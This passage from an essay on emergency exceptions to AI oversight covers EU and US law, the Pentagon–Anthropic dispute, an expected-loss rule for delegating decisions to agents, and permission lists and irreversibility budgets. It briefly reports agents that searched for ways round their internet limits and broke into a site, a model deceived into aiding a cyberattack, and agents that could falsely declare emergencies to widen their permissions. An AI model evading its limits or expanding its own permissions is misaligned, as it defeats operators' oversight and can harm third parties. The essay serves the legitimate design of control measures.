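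| US pilots | Meet an in-flight emergency | Immediate action, only as far as the emergency requires | The pilot alone | Written report if the FAA requests it |
| EU, high-risk AI before assessment | Protect public security, life or physical safety | Exceptional reasons or an imminent threat | Market surveillance authority, during or after the use | Request without undue delay; stop and discard outputs after a refusal |
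| EU, real-time biometric identification | A few policing purposes in the Act | Impossible to get approval first; minimum use only | Court or independent authority | Request within 24 hours; stop and delete data after a refusal |

Of the two European provisions, Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, although police in a given country also need a national law that sets detailed rules. Article 46 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it currently has almost no practical effect because, in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI. Those sections define which systems are high-risk and what requirements apply to them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

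The delay did not cover Article 46, because that article is in Section 5, as Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* shows. The law therefore contains an emergency exception to an assessment that it does not yet effectively require. A civil protection agency that wants to use a new flood model this winter will have to look to other laws and its own procedures for limits on what it may do.

### Robotaxis and local emergency officials

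Since July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has let local officials close an area to driverless vehicles in an emergency by sending robotaxi companies an electronic message. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies have two minutes after receiving the message to direct their fleets to leave the area, and no driverless vehicle may enter until the incident is over. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override so they can move a car that is in the way.

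The two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction, not the time the cars take to leave. A robotaxi may need much longer to get out of a street full of fire engines, and one that has stopped because the traffic lights have failed may not get out at all. The telephone line and the manual override therefore matter as much as the order to leave.

This arrangement divides authority according to what each party knows. The fire chief knows where the fire is and which streets the crews need, but not where the robotaxis are. The company can locate and redirect every car, but it might not learn about the fire until its cars are blocking the road. The Department of Motor Vehicles, which is not at the scene, can penalize the company afterwards by suspending its permit or restricting where, how fast and in what weather its fleet may drive.

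The company does not have to agree that there is an emergency. The geofencing power only keeps vehicles out of an area. It would be worrying if officials could also make the cars drive through red lights or carry people out of a fire zone. A mistaken order might strand some passengers and cost the company fares, but that is a small harm compared with the benefit of clear streets when the danger is real. Someone could forge an order to cause the same harm deliberately, so companies need a reliable way to check who sent it.

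A local official is less suited to loosening the rules. A fire chief who knows that a district is on fire may still not know whether a robotaxi can drive safely through smoke. Only the company's engineers, or a regulator who has studied their tests, could judge that. Anyone with a good view of the danger can therefore be given authority to restrict an AI system, but authority to loosen the rules should also require knowledge of the system.

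### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The supplier of an AI model may know nothing about an emergency, even though it knows the system well. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly disputed whether a supplier's restrictions should still apply during an attack. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, but it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

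*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an early December 2025 conversation between Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help because of its rule on autonomous weapons if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

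Anthropic called this account "patently false". Its spokesman said every version of its proposed contract language would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. People familiar with the company's view said it had offered an explicit exception. Amodei repeated that position when he met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February.

The accounts also differ in detail. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* dates the conversation to January and identifies the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. In that version, a defence official described Amodei's answer as an invitation to call the company and work it out. No recording or transcript has settled what Amodei said, but both sides agree that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence by late February.

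SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* covers a podcast in which Michael later explained why this was not enough. He imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, when a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at. He argued that an automatic response would carry little risk because the interception would happen in space and the target would be a weapon. He said Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. The Pentagon therefore demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

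The 90-second scenario is a strong argument against having to ask the supplier during an attack. The hypothetical company's reviewers need two minutes for one ordinary request, even with the logs in front of them. An Anthropic employee would first have to answer the phone and understand the situation. The NRC's reasons for leaving its own staff out of emergency decisions at nuclear plants also apply, since the supplier would take on responsibility for an attack it could not see.

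The scenario is a much weaker argument against limits that the two sides agree on beforehand. Missile defence is one of the most predictable emergencies a military can face, and a written exception for it takes no time to use. Michael's better point was about situations that nobody had predicted. The nuclear rule offers a solution for those, though neither side is reported to have proposed it. The contract could let a named officer depart from a restriction when lives are in immediate danger and no permitted action would protect them, provided the officer reports it to an independent reviewer soon afterwards. This clause would cover an unexpected drone swarm but not mass surveillance, which takes months to organise and so leaves plenty of time to ask for permission.

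An emergency clause would not have resolved Anthropic's other objection, that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, because urgency can justify giving a system more permission without making it more capable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, largely agreed with the company. O'Brien (2026), in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*, quotes him calling its limits "reasonable" and warning that large language models were not ready for national security settings. The European approach is sounder in this respect because it lets the authorities use a system without waiting for an assessment but still requires the system to meet the standard.

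The Pentagon also accepts that some limits should survive a crisis. It told reporters that a person would remain in the loop on every decision to use nuclear weapons, where the time to decide could be as short as in Michael's example. Its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, includes a waiver for urgent military need, so the military is used to working with rules and exceptions. It objected mainly to a private company writing them. That objection is reasonable, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier. However, "all lawful purposes" protects the public only as well as the law does, and Amodei argued that existing law had not caught up with what AI surveillance could do. Congress could set these limits more legitimately than a defence secretary or a chief executive.

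The negotiations ended without a compromise. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to accept its terms, and threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to designate it a supply chain risk. Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that Anthropic was a danger to it. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

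The Pentagon then formally made the designation, using a rule meant to keep foreign adversaries out of national security systems. This cut Anthropic off from defence work, and in early March 2026 the company said it would sue. A ruling on the designation would not by itself decide who may set limits on military AI in an emergency. According to Michael, Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so only the law and the military's own policies limit how it uses their models.

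### Claims of urgency and the AI's own judgment

Suppliers can also train their restrictions into a model, so that they have some effect even when nobody from the company is involved. People and other agents may then tell the model that an emergency justifies an exception. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, advises the model to be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency, and often to treat them as a reason to report a concern. It also asks Claude to check important approvals against other information. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, which may be false.

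OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. Text that a model finds in a web page, file or tool output has no authority by default, however it is presented. An agent that reads an email with the subject line "URGENT: delete the backups now" should treat those words as information rather than as an order.

This scepticism is sensible because fraudsters have long pretended to be in a hurry. But real emergencies also produce hurried messages from unfamiliar addresses. During the cyberattack on the hypothetical company, the security manager might lose access to her account and write to the agents from her own phone. An agent that follows its supplier's guidance should refuse to loosen any rule for her, and that refusal might help the intruder.

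The company can avoid most of this problem by announcing the operating state over a channel that only the people with authority can use, with a backup in case their accounts fail. The agents would then look up the current state instead of judging whether a message sounds genuine. The software that enforces the agents' permissions should read the same channel.

An agent may have good reasons to believe there is an emergency. It reads logs faster than any reviewer and might notice an intruder first. Letting it declare the crisis would save time, and if the declaration also expanded its permissions, it could act at once.

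A restriction that an agent can lift by itself hardly restricts it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been searching for ways around the limits on their internet access. If declaring an emergency had widened that access, it would have been another way around the limits. An agent could misuse such a declaration without intending any harm, because training that rewards finished tasks could teach it that calling a situation urgent removes obstacles, much as an employee might learn that invoices marked "urgent" get processed first.

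The problem grows with the number of agents. If each of the 200 agents wrongly declares an emergency once in 100,000 hours, that is about once in eleven years of continuous work. But together they run for 1,752,000 hours a year, so the company would have 17 or 18 false declarations annually. Asking a second agent to confirm each declaration would help little if both use the same model, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

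An agent also cannot be accountable in the way the older exceptions require. A senior operator or a pilot who abuses emergency authority can lose a licence and a career, and knows this before acting. An agent's operator can retrain it or switch it off afterwards to correct the problem, but there is little evidence that the prospect of this would make an agent more careful beforehand.

An agent should still be able to raise the alarm, ask for wider permissions and accept narrower ones without waiting for anyone. If it loses contact with its operators, it should keep to the last permissions it could verify. Any of those permissions that depend on a declared crisis should expire after a fixed time.

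## Deciding which functions gain autonomy and which lose it

After someone with the authority declares a crisis, the operator still has to decide what the AI system may do without asking. Each function needs its own decision, because functions differ in how fast someone must act and how much harm a mistake would do. In the hypothetical company with 200 agents, disconnecting a laptop and wiping a server are separate functions, even if the same agent can do both.

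Airline pilots already change how they share navigation with the aircraft's computers during a flight, as *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes. They usually steer and control the climb themselves during take-off. They may hand over the climb once they are in the air, hand over both during the cruise, and take one back for the descent. If designers had to assign each of these two functions permanently to the pilot or the computer, they would have only four possible designs, none of them practical.

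A function also has stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out), and designers can automate each to a different degree. For air traffic control, a committee of the US National Research Council favoured automating the first two stages extensively but wanted controllers to make most of the decisions. The company could likewise let its agents read and compare logs freely during an attack while a person decides how to respond.

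Automation can have levels of autonomy between asking permission and acting alone. An automatic system in some combat aircraft warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot responds firmly, the computer does nothing more. Otherwise it takes control and flies clear, so the pilot keeps the decision for as long as there is time to make it. The best level can depend on whether the operator wants to save time or mental effort. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated the response to a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. The work finished soonest when the automation gave people a limited time to veto each action, but their mental workload was lowest when it acted first and informed them afterwards.

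### The take-off decision

Inagaki's best-known analysis concerns an engine that fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. The standard rule depends on V1, a speed the crew calculates for each take-off. If the engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. At or above V1, the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway, so the pilot should take off and make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and start braking.

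Inagaki built a model in which the alert could be false and the pilot could hesitate or misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. Wrong and late decisions caused losses that varied with the circumstances. He calculated the expected loss after an alert by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the situation.

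The important addition in Inagaki's model was the time limit. As Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) explain, an earlier analysis by Sheridan and Parasuraman had compared people and machines only on the accuracy of their choices. With a time limit, a person who is usually right may still be the wrong one to decide if they tend to answer too late.

Designers can help the pilot decide faster instead of giving the computer authority. An "engine failure" message means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, and pilots can misjudge which applies. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" directly. In later experiments, however, he and his colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority shifted between pilot and computer.

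### The expected-loss rule

A simpler version of this reasoning works for AI agents. For any function that either a person or an agent could decide, let:

- p be the chance that the person's decision comes too late
- h be the person's error rate when the decision is in time
- m be the agent's error rate
- W be the cost of a wrong action
- L be the cost of a late one

If a person decides, there are two ways to lose. The decision is late with probability p, which costs L. It is in time with probability 1 − p, and then it is wrong with probability h, which costs W. The person's expected loss is therefore (1 − p)hW + pL. If the agent is fast enough never to be late, its expected loss is mW. The company should delegate the decision when:

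mW < (1 − p)hW + pL

Suppose the company's reviewers are wrong 2 percent of the time (h = 0.02) and its agents 10 percent of the time (m = 0.10). Disconnecting a laptop by mistake does 1 unit of damage, wiping a server by mistake does 500, and responding too late to an intruder does 20. On a quiet day one human decision in 1,000 comes too late (p = 0.001), and during an attack three in ten do (p = 0.3).

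| Function | Conditions | Person's expected loss | Agent's expected loss | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a laptop | Quiet day | 0.04 | 0.10 | Person |
| Disconnect a laptop | Attack | 6.0 | 0.10 | Agent |
| Wipe a server | Quiet day | 10 | 50 | Person |
| Wipe a server | Attack | 13 | 50 | Person |

During the attack, the agents should disconnect laptops on their own, even though they are still five times as likely as a reviewer to be wrong. They should not wipe servers without a reviewer's approval, even though reviewers are just as late in answering those requests.

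Solving the inequality for p gives the point at which a function should change hands:

p = (m − h)W / (L − hW)

For the laptop this is about 0.004, so the agents should take over once more than one human decision in 250 comes too late. For the server the formula gives 4, which is impossible for a probability. Even if every human decision about a server came too late, the loss would be 20, compared with 50 if the agents decided. For any function in which the agent makes more mistakes than the person, no amount of delay justifies delegating it if mW is greater than L.

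The company can often avoid a hard choice by splitting a function in two, such as separating disconnecting a server from wiping it. Disconnecting the server is reversible, so a mistake might cause a loss of only 10. During the attack, the expected loss for that step is 1 if an agent decides and 6.1 if a person does, so the agent should decide. Once the intruder can no longer reach the server, a reviewer can take an hour to decide whether to wipe it.

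Functions also affect one another because they share the same reviewers. Delegating routine, low-stakes decisions to the AI system gives reviewers time for those with higher stakes. If 220 of the 300 requests an hour during an attack are to disconnect laptops, delegating those leaves 80, which is within the 90 the three reviewers can clear.

The company should do these calculations before an attack and attach the results to its crisis state. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, who observed that when people most need an automated aid, they have little attention to spare for managing it. In one laboratory study Inagaki reviews, people who were tired from doing several tasks at once were less likely to turn the automation on, even when they were supposed to. Another found that letting people decide when to switch the automation on could be less beneficial when their workload rose abruptly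 or unexpectedly.

The formula counts only needless actions as mistakes, but an agent can also overlook an infected laptop, a loss closer to 20 than to 1. Mistakes may also do more harm together than separately. Disconnecting one healthy laptop is a nuisance, but disconnecting every laptop would stop the company from working, and agents that use the same model could easily do that. W should therefore reflect the largest mistake that a single fault could cause. Someone also has to choose W and L, which for a hospital or a weapon means putting lives on the same scale as other losses. Of the four oversight arrangements, only human in command leaves such choices to people.

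### Error rates during a crisis

A crisis puts an agent in conditions it wasn't tested in, so its error rate, m, is likely to rise at the same time as p. The decision about laptops would hold even if the agents needlessly disconnected a laptop in half of all cases, because their expected loss would be 0.5, far below the reviewers' 6.0. A higher error rate strengthens the case for keeping people in charge of server wipes.

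The choice is most sensitive to the agent's error rate for the functions in between. Suppose that cutting off a branch office by mistake causes a loss of 50. During the attack, a reviewer's expected loss would be 6.7. The agent's would be 5 with an error rate of 10 percent but 10 with an error rate of 20 percent. The agent should have this function only if its error rate stays below 13.4 percent, and the company is unlikely to know the rate that precisely. A cautious company would calculate the agent's expected loss using the highest plausible value of m and leave the decision with people if the result exceeds the reviewer's. Experiments on AI under pressure could narrow the range of plausible values.

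People also make more mistakes in a crisis. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and fixation on an expected attack might have distorted the crew's reading of the data. However, even if the reviewers' error rate in the branch office example quadrupled to 8 percent, their expected loss would be 8.8, still less than the agent's 10 at its higher error rate.

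Operators can keep their estimate of m up to date only if they monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this is not yet a failure, but a commander could not confidently apply the rule to a system that might go unmonitored.

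### Patriot and Aegis

Missile defence seems well suited to the rule, because there may be only seconds or minutes to act and a late response can be disastrous. Two American systems have long let their crews change how much is automated. One is Patriot, a ground-based system whose radar tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each engagement. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless the operator stops it.

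Aegis does a similar job on warships, and Inagaki lists three modes for it. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In automatic special mode, the system does everything except press the fire button, which the operator must do. In fully automated mode, the system defends the ship without the operator, who might not finish the necessary steps in time.

Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The next day an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on, fired at the radar and hit a Patriot battery, though nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

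A British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's friend-or-foe signal, probably because of a power failure. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had limited information about what else was in the air. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

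A person approved that launch, so human approval did not prevent the error. The expected-loss rule treats h and m as separate numbers, but an operator who relies on the machine's classification will repeat its mistakes, and h will approach m. If they become equal, approval adds delay without catching errors. Operators need independent information, such as a second radar or a flight plan, for their approval to be worth the time it takes.

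The F/A-18 incident involved a different failure. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the Army had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping Patriot launchers on standby. When a unit then saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Inagaki describes a similar confusion in the crash of an Airbus at Nagoya in 1994. The pilot had accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing, then tried to land while it was set to climb. Changing modes for each function is safe only if everyone involved knows which mode is active and what will happen next.

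In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It credited the system with eight confirmed successes and one probable success in nine engagements with ballistic missiles, but found that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed very poorly and that air-defence units had not shared a common picture of the sky. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot batteries. That created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate was dangerous.

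In terms of the rule, the crews' settings suited a large L and a high p, although most of what they saw was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support it. The US military has since replaced the friend-or-foe system it used in 2003. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for decades, has argued that operators also need much deeper training, because someone who watches a screen for hours and then has seconds to overrule the system has little real control.

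Under the expected-loss rule, defence against ballistic missiles and defence against aircraft would be separate functions. The case for automatic fire is stronger against ballistic missiles, because they leave less time and friendly aircraft do not normally fly like them. However, in both fatal incidents the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile, which put the aircraft in the category with the least time for a second look. Separate rules therefore depend on reliably identifying which function applies, and that step may need the most testing.

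### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, also treats some functions differently from others. The current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Normally three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it.

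The directive exempts certain defensive weapons from this review. To qualify, a weapon has to meet all of these conditions:

- Operators can step in and stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.
- The weapon selects materiel, meaning equipment, and not people.
- It defends an installation with personnel or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.
- The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack, which aims to overwhelm the defence with many weapons at once.

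A separate exemption covers the supervised defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. These conditions roughly match the cases in which the expected-loss rule favours a machine, since delay is likely and harmful. The restriction to materiel limits W less than it might seem to, because a crewed aircraft counts as materiel.

An exempt weapon must still go through testing and allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders may not use or modify it for a purpose outside the exemptions without specific approval. A gun that defends a base against rockets cannot become an autonomous attack weapon just because a war has started. If engineers add or revise an operating state, the directive calls for extra tests of how the weapon behaves in it. "Operating state" here refers to the weapon's status, but software with a special mode for emergencies would presumably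 need such tests.

Under the waiver for urgent military need, any of four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to set aside the senior review. The directive's requirements for testing and human judgment remain in force. The waiver can therefore get a weapon to the military sooner, but it does not let a crew ignore the rules during an attack. It is still a large exception, because the text sets no expiry date and does not require anyone to complete the skipped review later. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and be open about its reviews.

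Congress has since required the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, under a law reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The secretary must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The deadline is much longer than the one hour a nuclear plant has to report, but a weapon usually takes more than 30 days to reach the field.

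Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this. It expressly covers weapons that engage targets without further human input, and it does not define the appropriate level of judgment. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats explained in 2016 that this flexibility was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. The article also describes drones that could carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly need an operator's consent before they attack. A military can therefore change a weapon's autonomy through policy alone.

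The first version of the directive dates from 2012. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart, a working group and ethical principles but no major new limits. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered another update by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published that update, although it may have issued it privately.

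US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a quick revision of the rules could put American and allied forces at risk if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Senator Gallego's office (2026) said he had also asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems. Given the friendly fire in 2003, that is a sensible question to ask before loosening the rules.

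Congress may settle part of the matter. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's draft that would write the existing review process into law. The draft would also require a way for operators to take manual control, and it would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The database would be particularly useful for the expected-loss rule, because near misses are far more common than disasters and would give a better estimate of m.

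### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland is an emergency system for small aircraft that takes over when the pilot cannot fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses a suitable airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands the aircraft, brings it to a stop and shuts down the engines.

On 20 December 2025, Garmin's Autoland system landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver. Garmin reported this as the system's first use in a real emergency. The aircraft had lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, Autoland engaged automatically because of the low pressure. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but they chose to leave Autoland on because of the difficult conditions, including icing and mountainous terrain.

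The rule strongly favours using Autoland when a lone pilot is unconscious. A human decision will almost certainly come too late, and the aircraft will crash if nothing takes control. A bad automatic landing could do little more harm than doing nothing, so even a fairly unreliable system would be worth using. Patriot is different because a mistake can destroy an aircraft that was in no danger. Autoland's task also has a clear end, with the aircraft stopped on a runway, and engineers can test the system on real runways beforehand.

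The Denver landing was a weaker case for delegation than that, because the pilots were conscious. Low cabin pressure was a sign that they might be incapacitated, but they could still switch Autoland off, so the mistaken assumption took no authority away from them. One successful landing is also weak evidence of the system's reliability, since a system that failed one time in ten would have had a 90 percent chance of success.

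### Time pressure that automation creates

The main objection to the rule is that it treats p as a fact about the world, when automating can itself create the time pressure. Faster machines make people late more often, and under the rule, that justifies giving more decisions to machines. At the hypothetical company, reviewers are late partly because only three people check the requests of 200 agents. A manager could dismiss two reviewers and use the resulting rise in p to justify giving the agents more autonomy.

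Military planners describe the same process on a larger scale. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* covers a revised US targeting doctrine from April 2026, which predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. According to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was crowding out human decisions while speeding up battle.

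But outside events set some deadlines. An incoming ballistic missile will arrive at the same time whether or not the defenders have automated their response, and a pilot close to V1 has a second or two whatever software is on board. The objection also does not change what an operator should do once an emergency has begun. During a cyberattack it is too late to hire more reviewers, and refusing to delegate decisions about the laptops would only help the intruder.

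The objection is right about decisions that people make beforehand. The company should calculate p for the best arrangement it could reasonably have, rather than its current one. Reviewing 300 requests an hour at two minutes each would take ten people working without a break. Employing ten full-time reviewers for two attacks a year would be wasteful, but the company could train other staff to help. If a few trained colleagues would reduce p from 0.3 to 0.01, a reviewer's expected loss on the branch office would fall from 6.7 to about 1.2. The agent's would still be at least 5, so people should keep that decision. Decisions about the laptops would still go to the agents, by 0.10 to 0.22.

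The reply is weakest when two opponents are both automating. Each side's speed imposes a deadline on the other, so both can apply the rule correctly and still end up with less control than either wanted. A rule for one operator cannot fix this. The two sides would have to agree on limits, which is difficult because neither could easily check the other's software.

Even without an agreement, a military can distinguish defence from attack. Unlike a crew under missile fire, a commander planning a strike can often choose the deadline, and a late strike may mean only a missed opportunity. The 90-second scenario in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about defence, so it does not justify the same speed for every use.

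ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order that directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. The order covers equipment approval and does not change the rules for operating the equipment, but its advice is also sound for decisions about AI autonomy, as long as operators also ask what causes the delay. For each function it delegates, an operator could record where the deadline comes from and what it would take to extend it. An intruder who can reach the next machine in two minutes would be a good reason to delegate, while a full approval queue would be a reason to look at staffing first.

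## Writing the permitted actions for each operating state

Once the company has decided which functions its agents may handle alone, it needs a list of permitted actions that software can enforce. The crisis list widens some of the routine permissions and narrows others.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) calls this kind of change a lateral reconfiguration. The old and new sets of permissions each allow something the other forbids, so neither is stricter. A single scale from low to high autonomy, such as the levels attached to the Control Quality Score, cannot express such a change, so each action needs its own entry.

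| Action | Routine | Crisis | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Free | Free | Reading changes nothing, and the agents need the logs to find faults and intruders |
| Disconnect an infected laptop or server | Needs approval | Free | Someone can reconnect it later; reviewers are more accurate but often too late during an attack |
| Install a software update | Free | Needs approval | Updates are routine work, but during an attack one could erase the intruder's traces or close the hole the intruder used |
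| Try a new configuration on live machines | Needs approval | Forbidden | Experiments can wait, and their side effects could look like part of the attack |
| Delete a backup | Needs approval | Forbidden | Old backups take up space, but the company may need any of them to recover |
| Wipe a server | Needs approval | Needs approval | Nobody can undo it, but it may be the only sure way to remove an intruder |
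| Change its own permissions | Forbidden | Forbidden | An agent that could do this could cancel every other entry |

In the crisis state, one entry becomes less strict and three become stricter. Requiring approval for updates would lengthen the reviewers' queue, so the agents should postpone all updates except those that fix a weakness the intruder is using.

Each entry also needs conditions. "Disconnect an infected laptop" should specify what counts as infected, how many laptops the agents may disconnect in an hour, and which ones they must leave alone, such as the security team's. Shajari's framework forbids any consequential action that the list does not explicitly permit. This default is sensible because nobody can list every harmful action in advance.

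An agent's list of permitted actions may need to change even when the agent and its instructions stay the same. In Shajari's example, operators evaluated a trading agent under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption makes those assumptions false, so the agent might no longer be allowed to trade alone, only to make recommendations.

### The irreversibility budget

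Permitted actions can still do serious harm in combination. The irreversibility budget, which Sahoo uses as one input to the Control Quality Score, is meant to limit that harm. Each action a has a score ι(a) between 0 and 1, and the scores add up:

I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

Each action the agent takes has a score, which is supposed to reflect whether anyone can reverse the action, how much it affects and how urgently someone would have to reverse it. A read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting an order to release a weapon scores 1. The agent must pause for a new authorisation when the total score of its actions reaches its budget. It must also show its planned steps and how much of the budget they would use.

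Sahoo's example gives each drone a budget of 5.0. With the same budget and some invented scores, one of the company's agents might do the following during an attack:

| Step | Score per action | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs of 40 machines | 0 | 0 |
| Disconnect 15 laptops | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Disconnect 5 servers | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Reset 6 passwords | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| Disconnect 3 more laptops | 0.1 | 5.0: pause |

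The agent has taken 69 actions, none of them alarming on its own. A reviewer now sees that it has disconnected 18 laptops and 5 servers, and can decide whether that is a reasonable response or a sign that something is wrong with the agent.

This works only if the scores are right. Suppose that clearing a folder of temporary files scores 0.05, but on the attacked servers those folders hold the only traces of the intruder. The correct score would be 1, which would make the agent pause after five folders, but at 0.05 it can clear 100 before pausing.

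Scores that are too high also cause trouble. If the agents share a budget of 5.0 and disconnect 220 laptops an hour, a score of 0.1 produces about four pauses an hour. A score of 0.5 produces 22, each of which needs a reviewer.

Some errors arise because the scores are added together, even though the effect of one action can depend on another. For example, if two servers back each other up, disconnecting the first affects nobody, but then disconnecting the second stops the payroll. Each action still adds 0.4 to the total. To avoid this, the software would have to recalculate the score from the current state of the network, which is much harder than looking it up in a table.

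Even if every action is scored accurately, the budget cannot replace the list. An action that nobody can undo scores 1, so a budget of 5.0 would let an agent wipe five servers before it had to ask for approval. Wiping a server therefore needs approval every time. Sahoo's rule also counts only actions the agent has already taken, so an agent at 4.9 could take an action that scores 1 and pause only after reaching 5.9. The software should add the proposed action's score to the total before deciding whether to allow it.

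Separate budgets also allow a lot of combined action when there are many agents. With a budget of 5.0 each, the 200 agents could together disconnect 9,800 laptops without any having to pause. Sahoo's eight drones have individual budgets that add up to 40 but a collective limit of 25, and the company would need a similar collective limit.

Sahoo has the agent's own tool-use module keep the running total and asks the buyer to verify that the agent cannot bypass it. Keeping the total in a separate program would be safer.

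### Enforcement outside the model

An AI model's own restraint can fail when someone lies to it. In November 2025, a leading AI developer disclosed that its model had done most of the work in a cyberattack on roughly 30 organisations, according to Burak Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The attackers had convinced the model that it was carrying out an authorised defensive exercise. A crisis list written into an agent's prompt would have the same weakness.

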